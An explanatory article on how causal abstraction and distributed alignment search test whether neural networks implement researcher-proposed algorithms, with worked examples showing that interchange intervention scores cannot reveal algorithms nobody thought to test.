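# How researcher-proposed causal models limit which algorithms interpretability can find in a neural network

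## What it means to test whether a network runs an algorithm

A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron holds one number, its activation, which depends on the activations in the previous layer and on numerical weights that training sets automatically. Nobody writes down the steps of the computation, so a network can solve a task perfectly without its makers knowing how. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone with access to the network can read every weight and activation. But a person cannot understand the computation from a list of millions of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore look for an algorithm that a person can follow and that matches what happens inside the network.

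Causal abstraction tests whether a network runs an algorithm that a researcher has proposed. The researcher pairs the algorithm's intermediate variables with parts of the network, changes both in matching ways and compares the results. The most widely used method for finding the pairing is distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it by gradient descent, the same kind of optimisation used to train networks.

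### One function, several algorithms

Psychologists use a task called hierarchical equality to study abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The input is four items. The output is True if the first two items and the last two have the same relation (the items are equal in both pairs or different in both pairs) and False otherwise. In symbols, the task is (w = x) = (y = z). For example, two pentagons followed by two triangles give True, while two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square give False.

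The obvious procedure compares the first two items, compares the last two, and checks whether the two answers agree. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) contrasts this with a second procedure, which also compares the first two items but then computes the complete answer from all four in one step and copies it to the output. If the items can only be 0 or 1, a third procedure works without comparing any pairs. It counts the ones and outputs True if the count is even.

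| Algorithm | First intermediate variable | Second intermediate variable | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Are the first two items equal? | Are the last two items equal? | Check whether the two values agree |
| Direct | Are the first two items equal? | The complete answer, from all four items | Copy the second variable |
| Counting (items 0 or 1 only) | How many ones are there? | Is that number even? | Copy the second variable |

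Each row is a decomposition of the function, a way of splitting the computation into intermediate variables and steps. The three algorithms give the same answer for every input made of zeros and ones, so nobody can tell from inputs and outputs alone which one a machine uses.

### Causal models and interventions

Researchers compare the inner workings of procedures by writing each procedure as a causal model. A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. In the pairwise algorithm, the inputs are A1 to A4, the intermediate variables are B1 and B2, and the output is C. The mechanism of B1 returns True when A1 equals A2, the mechanism of B2 does the same for A3 and A4, and the mechanism of C returns True when B1 equals B2. To run the model, one sets the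 inputs and computes the other variables in order. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are neurons, their values are real numbers, and each mechanism uses the network's weights to compute a weighted sum, usually followed by a simple nonlinear function.

In an intervention, the researcher overrides a variable's mechanism by fixing the variable at a chosen value, regardless of its inputs, and recomputes everything downstream. Interventions can distinguish algorithms that give the same outputs on ordinary runs. Flipping B1 in the pairwise algorithm flips the output, but flipping the corresponding variable in the direct algorithm has no effect because no later step uses it.

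Fixing B2 at True is easy on paper, but in a network the researcher has to know which activations represent True. An interchange intervention, which much of the literature calls activation patching, solves this by taking the activations from another run. The researcher runs the network on one input, called the source, and records the activations in some part of it. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, called the base, and overwrites the same part with the recorded values before the run continues to the output. Another advantage of this method is that the network really produces the inserted values on some input.

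Researchers use the algorithm to predict what the network should output after a swap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues work through an example in which the base is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square and the source is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Both inputs give False when run normally. Only the first pair matches in the base, so B1 is True and B2 is False, while only the last pair matches in the source, so B1 is False and B2 is True. Copying B2 from the source into the base makes both values True, and the pairwise algorithm then outputs True. A network that runs this algorithm should therefore output True once the researcher swaps the right neurons. If the swapped neurons had held the source's final answer instead, the swap would have pushed the output towards False.

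### When an algorithm is an abstraction of a network

The general theory is older than its use on neural networks and comes from the question of when two causal models at different levels of detail describe the same system. A gas, for example, can be described by the motion of its molecules or by its temperature and pressure. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) answered that the two models must agree about the effects of interventions, and gave a case where they don't. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and ran diet experiments to see what raising it would do. Some found that it increased disease and others found that it lowered it, because total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. The effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which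 kind is raised, so no consistent causal model can have total cholesterol as its only variable between diet and disease.

The formal condition makes this precise. Let L be the detailed model (here, the network) and H the simpler one (the candidate algorithm). Let τ be a function that translates states of L into states of H, and let ω translate interventions on L into interventions on H. Then for every intervention i that has a translation,

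τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

The researcher can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the resulting state into a state of the algorithm. Alternatively, the researcher can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm under it. Causal abstraction holds when these two procedures always give the same result. This is a much stronger requirement than agreement on ordinary inputs, which covers only interventions that set the input and change nothing else.

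Beckers and Halpern (2018) compared several versions of the relation in *Abstracting Causal Models* and judged constructive abstraction to be the cleanest and arguably the easiest to use. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of low-level variables, no two groups overlap, and the translation ignores any low-level variables left over. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) then applied the framework to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They align neural representations with the variables of an interpretable causal model and use interchange interventions to check whether the representations have the causal properties of those variables.

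Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a hand-built network that shows what such an alignment looks like. Its first hidden layer has four neurons. The first two compute A1 − A2 and A2 − A1, replacing any negative result with zero, so both are zero when A1 and A2 are equal and exactly one is positive when they differ. The other two neurons do the same for A3 and A4. B1 corresponds to the first pair of neurons and B2 to the second, and the translation checks whether the two activations in each pair are equal. The alignment leaves out the second hidden layer, which combines the results.

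With few enough inputs, a researcher can check the condition exhaustively. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues did so on a larger hand-built network that takes four items, each with one of three shapes, and so has 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. Swapping one variable gives 6,561 combinations of base and source, and swapping both variables from separate sources gives 531,441. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them.

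Trained networks seldom match an algorithm so exactly, and they usually have too many possible inputs to test them all. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the candidate algorithm predicts. If a researcher samples 1,000 combinations of base and source inputs and the outputs agree on 930, the IIA is 93%. An IIA of 100% over all possible combinations means that the outputs agree after every swap. When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. IIA compares only final outputs, and its value depends on which combinations the researcher samples.

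### Neurons, directions and subspaces

Each variable in the hand-built networks had its own neurons, but there is no reason to expect training to produce this arrangement. Researchers have known since the 1980s that a single neuron often helps represent several concepts, and they call such neurons polysemantic.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a very small network to show how a neuron-by-neuron test can go wrong. The network computes "p and q" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons, and its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden neuron holds a mixture of p and q. The output layer adds the two activations, subtracts 1.8 and outputs True if the result is positive, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. The candidate algorithm stores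 p in one variable and q in another, then combines them.

Suppose the researcher aligns the variable for p with the first hidden neuron and uses p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. After the swap, p and q are both 1, so the algorithm predicts True. In the network, the hidden activations are −0.34 and 0.94 in the base run and 0.60 and 1.28 in the source run. Replacing the base run's first activation with the source run's gives 0.60 and 0.94. Their sum minus 1.8 is −0.26, so the network outputs False and the candidate algorithm fails the test.

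The failure comes from the coordinates used to describe the activations. If the researcher rotates the two activations back by 20 degrees, the first new coordinate equals p and the second equals q. Swapping the first new coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, the total is 0.08, and the output is True. The algorithm now passes this swap and all the others, although the network itself has not changed.

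This is why researchers talk about directions and subspaces as well as neurons. A layer of n neurons can be treated as a space with n axes, one for each neuron, where each state of the layer is a point. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the direction along its own axis. A subspace is everything that a set of directions spans, such as the plane spanned by two directions.

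The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode variables in linear subspaces of their activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) places it between a narrower and a wider position. The narrower one, the privileged bases hypothesis, is that the neurons themselves are the units that carry information. The wider one is that a network can encode information in any nonlinear form. The paper uses the term "alignment map" for the function that re-describes the activations before the swap. The map must be invertible, so that the researcher can change part of the new description and convert the result back into activations. It must also put separate variables of the algorithm into separate parts of that description. The 20-degree rotation is a linear alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

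### Two orders of work

Everything described so far starts from an algorithm that someone already had in mind. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) calls this order of work "what-then-where". The researcher first states what the network might be computing, then searches the activations for a place where the algorithm's variables fit, using IIA to measure the fit.

In the opposite order, "where-then-what", researchers first look for a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that reproduces the whole network's behaviour on the task. They judge the circuit by how often its outputs differ from the network's. They then ask what its parts compute, for example by finding the inputs that activate a given component most strongly, and infer the algorithm from their own interpretation of the components.

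Méloux and colleagues note that the what-then-where order has no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test. Researchers have proposed a few by hand, out of a vast number of possible ones. In the task with four items, a researcher who thinks of comparing pairs will write down the pairwise algorithm, look for B1 and B2, and get a score for how well they fit. The counting algorithm gets no score unless somebody thinks of it. Can testing the proposed algorithms give any sign that a better description is missing?

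A second question is which alignment maps to permit. In the direct algorithm, one variable holds the answer for the first pair and the other holds the complete answer. Those two values determine whether the last pair matches, so an invertible map turns every state of the direct algorithm into a state of the pairwise one. Under that map, the pairwise algorithm is an abstraction of the direct one, even though no variable in the direct algorithm stands for the last pair. But interventions become odd, because setting B1 to True means fixing one variable of the direct algorithm and also rewiring the other so that it depends on the last two items alone. Geiger, Harding and Icard use this example to ask whether the direct algorithm should count as implementing the pairwise one, and they define implementation only relative to a chosen class of permitted maps. The wider that class is, the more of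 the algorithm may come from the map rather than the network.

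## How distributed alignment search works and what the researcher fixes in advance

Distributed alignment search (DAS) restricts the alignment map to rotations of a layer's activations and uses gradient descent to find the rotation under which the network agrees best with the candidate algorithm. Before DAS, researchers tested groups of neurons one at a time, but even a modest layer contains too many groups to test them all. Geiger and colleagues, who introduced the method, estimated that testing every group of 32 neurons in a layer of 768 would take about 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. They put DAS's runtime on that layer at 1,105 seconds.

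### Turning the algorithm into training data

The researcher starts with a network that already solves the task and writes a candidate algorithm for the same task as a causal model. For hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues wrote three candidates, all of which solve the task perfectly. The first was the pairwise algorithm. The second stored whether the first two items are equal, the third stored the identity of the first item, and both computed everything else in the last step.

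The researcher also chooses which layer to search and how many of its dimensions each variable gets. In one version of the equality experiment, the layer had 16 neurons and each of the pairwise algorithm's two variables got eight dimensions, so together they took up the whole layer.

The researcher then prepares training examples, each consisting of a base input, one or more source inputs, a choice of variables to swap, and the output that the network should give after the swap. To get that output, the researcher runs the algorithm on the base with the chosen variables set to their source values. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, gives an example in which the candidate algorithm adds two-digit numbers and has a variable for the carry. The base is 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, and the source is 30 + 47, where it is 0. With the source's carry, the algorithm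 outputs 32 for the base instead of 42. A network that stores the carry in the swapped part of its activations should also answer 32 after the swap.

For each candidate causal model of the equality task, Geiger and colleagues generated 640,000 training examples and 19,200 test examples, with equal numbers of True and False outputs. When a candidate had two variables, some examples replaced the value of one variable with its value from a single source input, and others replaced both values, each from a different source input.

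### The swap in rotated coordinates

DAS performs each swap with a distributed interchange intervention, which replaces the activations of the chosen layer according to this formula:

F\*(b) = R⁻¹( Proj₀(R(F(b))) + Proj₁(R(F(s₁))) + … + Projₖ(R(F(sₖ))) )

Here b is the base input, and s₁ to sₖ are the source inputs, one for each variable that the researcher swaps. F(b) is the list of the layer's normal activations on b, and F\*(b) is the list that replaces it. The rotation R describes the same activations in new coordinates. The researcher divides these coordinates into one block for each swapped variable and a remainder, block 0. Projⱼ keeps the coordinates in block j and sets the others to zero.

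The formula takes the remainder from the base run and each variable's block from its own source run. It adds the pieces and applies R⁻¹, the reverse rotation, to turn the result back into ordinary activations. The network then continues from that layer to its output. Because the blocks don't overlap, swapping one leaves the others unchanged.

In the two-neuron network that computes "p and q", the swap for p failed on the original neurons and succeeded once R rotated the activations by −20 degrees. A rotation in two dimensions depends only on its angle, so we can see what the search would find at each angle. The table gives the network's output after swapping the coordinate assigned to p, where a positive output means True. The algorithm predicts True for both swaps, so both outputs should be positive.

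| Angle by which R rotates | Base (0, 1), source (1, 1) | Base (1, 1), source (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.26 | 0.42 |
| −10° | −0.06 | 0.28 |
| −20° | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| −30° | 0.14 | −0.16 |

A search that used only the first pair of inputs would go past −20 degrees, because the output keeps rising beyond that angle. The second pair rules out −30 degrees. In that pair p is 1 in both inputs, so swapping p should change nothing, but at −30 degrees the swap also copies part of q. Across all 16 combinations of base and source, every swap of p or q gives the right output at any angle from about −14 to −23 degrees, so even in this tiny network a range of rotations gives an IIA of 100%.

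### Training the rotation and scoring it

Gradient descent improves a quantity by following its slope, and IIA has no useful slope. Turning R from −16 to −17 degrees in the small network leaves every answer the same, while at the edge of the range an answer flips all at once. DAS therefore trains on cross-entropy, which depends on the probability that the network gives to the expected output:

Loss(R) = −Σ log P(y after the swap under R)

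The sum runs over the training examples, and y is the candidate algorithm's predicted output for each. Suppose a logistic function turns the small network's output into a probability of True. For base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the probability is 0.43 without rotation and 0.52 at −20 degrees, so the loss on this example falls from 0.83 to 0.65. The loss changes smoothly between those angles, so gradient descent can adjust the angle to reduce it.

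DAS changes only R during training, while the network's weights and the candidate algorithm stay fixed. Interchange intervention training uses the same kind of loss, but it changes the network until it behaves like the algorithm. DAS also keeps R orthogonal, so R preserves lengths and angles and cannot stretch some directions to make a swap stronger.

A full rotation of a layer with n neurons is a table of n × n numbers, or about 262,000 for a layer of 512. But the swap depends only on which subspace each variable gets, so Geiger and colleagues point out that DAS could learn only the directions that span that subspace. A variable with a two-dimensional subspace in a layer of 512 would then need about 1,000 numbers.

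After training, the researcher measures IIA, preferably on pairs of inputs that were not in the training data. The result depends partly on where gradient descent started, because the search can settle on a rotation that is better than similar rotations but not the best overall. A low score can therefore come from a failed search as well as from a poor candidate. Geiger and colleagues ran each search from three random starting points and reported the best result.

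### What the researcher supplies

Gradient descent finds the rotation, while the researcher supplies the variables of the causal model, their values and mechanisms, the distribution of base and source inputs, the layer, and the size of each subspace. Geiger and colleagues state in their paper's appendix that the main prerequisites are a partial or complete causal graph of how the data arise and a way to sample inputs that differ in the values of the graph's variables.

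The values a variable can take determine which inputs are interchangeable as sources for it. B1 in the pairwise algorithm is either True or False, so a source that begins with two pentagons and a source that begins with two triangles supply the same value. DAS looks for a subspace where swapping in the activations from either source has the same effect on the output, and the algorithm's mechanisms determine what that effect should be.

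The choice of inputs can change the score on its own. Suppose the researcher aligns p with the first neuron of the small network, without any rotation, and swaps that neuron's value. If all 16 combinations of base and source are sampled equally often, 15 give the right output, for an IIA of about 94%. Most of these swaps are easy to pass because the answer should be False and the network's output is well below zero. The new value of p should turn False into True in only two combinations. One of them fails, so a researcher who tested only those two would report an IIA of 50%.

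*MIB* warns that simple ways of sampling source inputs can leave out crucial cases. Its tests exclude every example in which the model answers the base or a source input incorrectly, so they only measure how the model works when it succeeds.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses carefully designed pairs to look for a carry variable in two checkpoints of a language model. The base and source are four-digit problems that differ in the carry entering one column. The researchers matched the preceding output digit and kept the carry leaving the column the same, so the expected answer changes in a single digit. These restrictions help separate the carry from other things that usually change with it, but the researchers had to have the carry in mind to impose them.

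The researcher also chooses where to search. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, usually words or parts of words, and have a separate list of activations for each token at every layer. In an experiment with BERT, an older language model with 12 layers, Geiger and colleagues tried three layers and searched at only one token, the marker at the start of the input whose final activations BERT uses to classify the text. A rotation covering all the tokens in a layer would have needed about 15.4 billion numbers.

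Standard DAS also requires a separate run for each subspace size. If the subspace is too small, it may miss part of the variable, and if it is too large, the swap may carry over other information. Researchers usually try a few sizes and compare the scores.

### Learning the size of the subspace

Boundless DAS is a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions each variable needs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues developed it in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) because searching a layer with 1,024 dimensions would in principle take 1,024 runs of ordinary DAS, one for each possible number of dimensions. In practice, researchers using ordinary DAS pick some of these numbers by rule of thumb and may miss the one that works.

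The method places the rotated coordinates in a row and marks off a stretch for each variable with adjustable boundaries. A coordinate inside the stretch comes mostly from the source, and one outside it comes mostly from the base. The weight on the source for coordinate k is

sigmoid((k − start)/β) × sigmoid((end − k)/β),

where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and β controls how sharp the boundaries are. Suppose a stretch runs from 10 to 20. With β = 5, coordinate 15 takes 53% of its value from the source, and coordinate 25, which lies outside, still takes 26%. With β = 0.5, the figures are almost exactly 100% and 0%.

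Training begins with blurred boundaries because gradient descent cannot adjust a size that jumps from one whole number to the next. With partial swaps, moving a boundary slightly changes the output slightly, so the same cross-entropy loss can train both the boundaries and the rotation. The method lowers β during training, then rounds every weight to 0 or 1 for the final evaluation, which turns the partial swaps back into ordinary ones.

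Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gives a lower and an upper price and asks the model to say yes only if a third amount lies between them. The researchers wrote four candidate algorithms by hand:

- One checks whether the amount is above the lower price and leaves everything else to the last step.
- One checks the lower and upper prices separately and then combines the two answers.
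- One computes the midpoint between the two prices and asks whether the amount is close enough to it.
- One stores the two prices together as a single interval and compares the amount with it at the end.

Two of the four candidate causal models, the ones that check a boundary, fitted well. The researchers also chose seven of the network's 32 layers and a range of tokens near the end of the prompt, and they required variables in the same candidate to have subspaces of equal size.

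The learned size of a subspace doesn't necessarily match how much space the variable needs. In Wu and colleagues' successful runs, each variable took up 5–10% of the layer. In the carry experiment, which also used Boundless DAS, the learned subspaces had 2,137 and 2,102 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions, about half in each checkpoint. When two numbers are added, a carry is either 0 or 1, so a single direction could in principle hold it.

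### Finding where a named concept sits

Boundless DAS still requires the researcher to try one token after another. Information about a person or place is not always at the last token of its name, though many studies assume it is. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of token with a hypernetwork, a second neural network whose output determines how to intervene on the one being studied.

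The researcher gives HyperDAS a description in words, such as "the country of a city", along with a base prompt, such as "Vienna is in", and a source prompt, such as "I love Paris". HyperDAS's hypernetwork takes as input the description and the target model's activations on both prompts. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token and, in this example, selects the last token of "Vienna" and the word "Paris".

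HyperDAS then computes the subspace by reflecting a learned set of perpendicular directions across a plane that depends on the description and the two prompts. This reflection, called a Householder transformation, keeps the directions perpendicular, so the result is still a valid subspace for a swap. After the swap, the target model completes the base prompt with "France".

The training signal comes from RAVEL, a dataset of entities with several attributes each. For example, the base prompt asks which field Albert Einstein studied and the source prompt mentions Marie Curie. If the researcher targets the field of study, the expected answer changes from physics to chemistry, but if they target the birth year, it should stay physics. These labels amount to a simple candidate algorithm in which each attribute has its own variable and the question determines which one the model reads out.

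Sun and colleagues scored each method on Llama3-8B by averaging how often a swap changed the targeted attribute and how often it left the other attributes unchanged. HyperDAS scored 84.7 out of 100 when they trained a separate version for each type of entity, compared with 76.0 for an earlier version of DAS that always used the last token of the name. Training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation.

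The extra freedom also meant that the hypernetwork could match the labels without finding where the attribute sits, by intervening somewhere effective only when the targeted attribute was the one in the base prompt's question. Sun and colleagues blocked this shortcut by hiding the base prompt's attribute from the hypernetwork. They still chose the layer after comparing several, and set the subspace to 128 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions after trying sizes from 32 to 2,048.

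| Item | DAS | Boundless DAS | HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables and their values | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher, through a named concept and labelled examples |
| Mechanisms that give the expected outputs | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher, through the labels |
| Base and source inputs | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher |
| Layer | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher |
| Token | Researcher | Researcher | Learned |
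| Size of the subspace | Researcher | Learned | Researcher |
| Directions of the subspace | Learned | Learned | Learned |

### Where the candidate algorithm comes from

The first three rows of the table are the same for every method. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this when they explain why a failed search doesn't prove that a network lacks structure. A variable may have a highly nonlinear form, and they are also "limited by the space of causal models we think to test ourselves".

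*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to improve these methods, based on the MIB benchmark, which also fixed parts of the analysis in advance. Entrants could submit a new map and a location for a variable, but the benchmark set the tasks and the pairing of base and source inputs. A better entry was therefore a better way of finding a given variable.

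A candidate can come from a prior analysis instead of intuition. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) first used a separate surrogate analysis to identify variables that might explain a model's answers, then used DAS to test whether the model represents and uses them. This makes the choice of candidate less arbitrary, but the proposal still comes from outside DAS. The source of the candidate matters because, as *MIB* notes, the concepts a language model uses may not correspond to those a person uses on the same task.

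DAS cannot propose an algorithm itself because its training labels already depend on one. In the equality task with items that are 0 or 1, suppose the base is 0, 0, 1, 0 and the source is 0, 1, 1, 1. Under the pairwise algorithm, swapping the first variable replaces "the first two items are equal" with "they are different". The last two items in the base are also different, so the expected output is True. Under the counting algorithm, the first variable is the number of ones, so swapping it replaces 1 with 3. The count is still odd, so the expected output is False.

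The same two inputs now have opposite labels. If the researcher trains on the pairwise labels, gradient descent searches for a rotation that makes the network output True, and no term in the loss involves the number of ones. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes DAS as searching for an alignment to one high-level model. To compare the two algorithms, the researcher has to write both, generate a set of labels from each and run the search twice. Geiger and colleagues suggest using the resulting IIA scores to rank the candidates.

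## What a high score leaves open

Ranking candidates by IIA picks out the best of the algorithms the researcher proposed. If the researcher left out a better description of the network, the scores of the others stay the same. A high IIA is still evidence, but only for the algorithm tested and on the inputs sampled.

Even a perfect match on the sampled inputs can support a wrong explanation. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online post, describes a causal model whose two inputs always have the same value. One variable causes the output and another is irrelevant. A simpler model that treats the irrelevant variable as the cause still meets the formal condition for causal abstraction while the inputs are equal, but it predicts the wrong output once they differ. A commenter suggested adding the condition "the inputs are equal" to the explanation.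 The poster replied that this would correct the predictions but would not make the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

A low IIA is harder to interpret because the algorithm may be wrong, or the researcher may have searched the wrong layer, used a map too weak to separate the variables, or stopped at a poor rotation. Even if the algorithm is wrong, the researcher can't tell from the score what should replace it.

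### Three candidates for the equality task

Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on hierarchical equality and ran DAS with each of their three candidate causal models. The table gives the IIA for the version with 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable.

| Candidate's intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each of the two pairs matches (the pairwise algorithm) | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
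| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The identity of the first item | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Each score is the best of three runs, measured on the training data. Half of the expected outputs are True, so guessing would score about 0.50.

In layer 1, the pairwise algorithm fits perfectly and the third candidate does no better than guessing. Geiger and colleagues also searched for the first item's identity within the subspace for the first pair, and that search scored 0.51. They concluded that the network encodes the relation between the items, not just the items themselves. This substantial finding came from comparing candidates that all solve the task.

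A low score can be misleading. In the same experiment, a researcher who searched only layer 3 would have found three candidates at about 0.50 and might have rejected them all. The pairwise algorithm fits the network in layer 1, and by layer 3 the network has probably combined the two relations into one answer. The choice of map also affects the scores. When Geiger and colleagues searched groups of neighbouring neurons in layer 1 without a rotation, the pairwise algorithm reached only 0.60 and the candidate with the first pair alone reached 0.64, which reversed the order of the top two.

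The success of the first candidate implies that the second is also correct, despite its score of 0.90. Both algorithms predict that when the researcher replaces the first pair's relation, the network should compare the new relation with that of the base's last pair. The eight dimensions that DAS found for this variable in the pairwise search would therefore give the second candidate a score close to 1.00, but DAS missed them in all three runs of the separate search for that candidate. In a network with 32 neurons per layer, both candidates scored 0.99 with 16 dimensions per variable.

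These two candidates describe the same computation at different levels of detail. The second includes the comparison of the last two items in its final step, where IIA doesn't test it. Swaps can test fewer steps in a less detailed algorithm, so a perfect score doesn't mean that the algorithm includes every step worth knowing about.

### A perfect score for a variable that came apart

Geiger and colleagues ran a second experiment on a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence makes another true. The two sentences differ in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment. If people are not playing sitars, it doesn't follow that they are not playing instruments, because they may be playing a different one.

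The main candidate had two variables, one for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether the sentences contain a negation. With 256 dimensions for each variable, it reached an IIA of 1.00 at layer 9. A candidate with only the entailment variable also reached 1.00, and one that stored a word's identity reached 0.96. These too are training-data scores from the best of three runs.

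On this evidence alone, layer 9 appears to hold a true-or-false value for whether the first word entails the second. Geiger and colleagues then froze the learned rotation and trained a second one inside the entailment subspace, to test whether half of its dimensions encoded the identity of one of the words. The scores were 0.97 to 0.98, depending on the size of the subspace. They concluded that the apparent entailment variable was a "data structure" containing the identities of the two words. The published scores cover only one half of the subspace, so the evidence that the other word is represented separately is less direct.

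A network that stores two words separately can pass a test for a stored entailment relation, because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. Suppose the base sentences use "bird" and "animal", the source sentences use "mallard" and "duck", and neither pair contains a negation. The first word entails the second in both cases, so swapping either the relation or both words should leave the answer unchanged. The difference appears only if the researcher swaps the second word alone, which produces "bird" and "duck". A bird need not be a duck, so a network that stores the words separately should change its answer. The entailment candidate has no variable for the second word, so its tests never include this swap.

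The perfect score did not indicate that the variable could be split. Geiger and colleagues found the second reading because they thought to look for word identities, wrote a candidate causal model that contained them and ran another search. If they had stopped at 1.00, they would have reported the entailment variable as their result.

The follow-up also shows how much a score can depend on the search. The second rotation found a 128-dimensional subspace that scored 0.98 for word identity. A direct search of the whole layer for the same variable, also with 128 dimensions, scored only 0.93, although the same subspace was available to it. Gradient descent can therefore produce a five-point gap between candidates, so a gap of that size is weak evidence about which algorithm is better.

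### Four candidates for Alpaca's price comparison

Wu and colleagues compared their four candidate causal models for Alpaca on examples kept out of training. For the baseline, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one.

| Candidate | Highest IIA | Approximate baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Check the lower price only | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Check the lower and upper prices separately | 0.86 | 0.50 |
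| Compare the amount with the midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Store both prices as an interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Alpaca answers correctly 85% of the time. IIA can exceed this figure because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than it reached on its own. Each score in the table is the highest across the layers and tokens searched, from the best of three runs.

Other tests also support the boundary checks. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation with prices fixed at $5.49 and $8.49, then applied it to prices of $2.51 and $5.51, and the IIA stayed at about 0.95. It was 0.83 both when they added irrelevant sentences to the start of the prompt and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". When they applied the method to a model of the same design with random weights, some locations reached an IIA of 0.69, about what always giving the most common answer would achieve,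 but the IIA fell to zero on the robustness checks.

These tests make it unlikely that the boundary variables are accidents of the training examples, but they don't show whether the variables are the best description. The candidate that checks only the lower price scored highest, although Wu and colleagues consider it incomplete. They suggest that aligning two variables at once is harder, which would explain why the fuller algorithm scored slightly lower. As in the equality task, choosing by score alone would favour the less detailed description.

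The evidence against the midpoint and interval candidates is weaker than it looks from the table. The two prices come before the amount in the prompt, but the search covered only the tokens from the amount onwards, plus the token just before it as a control. A network could compute the midpoint and store it at the earlier, unsearched tokens, then read it from there when it reaches the amount. The low scores are evidence against a midpoint variable in the places searched, but they don't rule one out elsewhere.

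Alpaca might use a procedure that Wu and colleagues did not score. For example, it might calculate how far the amount is from the nearer of the two prices and answer "No" if the amount is on the wrong side of that price. Wu and colleagues write that a score of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

### Testing every algorithm of a given kind

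Méloux and colleagues used networks and tasks small enough that they could test every candidate of a certain kind, rather than a hand-picked list. Their networks had two inputs, two hidden layers of two to five neurons each, and one output for each logical function the network had to compute, such as XOR, which is True when exactly one input is 1.

For a network with three neurons in each hidden layer, they listed all the formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT up to a fixed depth, leaving out versions that only change the order of terms. This gave 56 candidate algorithms. They tried every way of assigning each formula's intermediate steps to sets of neurons and measured the IIA. Four formulas reached a perfect score. Two fitted in two places each, and the other two in four.

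The four formulas have much in common. The first checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1. The second checks the negations of these, whether neither input is 1 and whether both are, and the matching variables are in the same neurons. The other two formulas use the same facts and add a redundant step. None of the four uses another familiar method for computing XOR, which checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

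The results about location are harder to dismiss as differences in naming. For the first formula, either of two neurons could represent "at least one input is 1" and give a perfect score. In a different XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found a total of 159 placements with perfect scores.

Across many networks of the same size, an average of 2.7 algorithms fitted perfectly, each in an average of 2.8 places. Among networks where at least one algorithm fitted perfectly, the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 with two neurons per hidden layer to about 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect placement.

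Méloux and colleagues still found many competing explanations when they started from the network instead of an algorithm. In the XOR network with 159 placements, they found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each.

The small scale that made these counts possible also makes it easier for several algorithms to fit. Two inputs that are each 0 or 1 give only four possible inputs and 16 combinations of base and source, so a variable can pass by matching the network on only 16 outputs. A richer task gives more chances to tell two algorithms apart. Consistent with this, the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logical functions at once, although the decline stopped after four. The number rose in larger networks, and it's unclear from these experiments which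 effect would matter more in a language model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

The search also used sets of whole neurons rather than learned rotations. Within a single layer, rotations include every such set and many other choices, so switching to DAS, which learns rotations, could add perfect fits but not remove any.

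Whether several perfect fits are a problem depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works for that purpose, and that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. Someone who wants to know which steps the network takes needs more than a perfect fit. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

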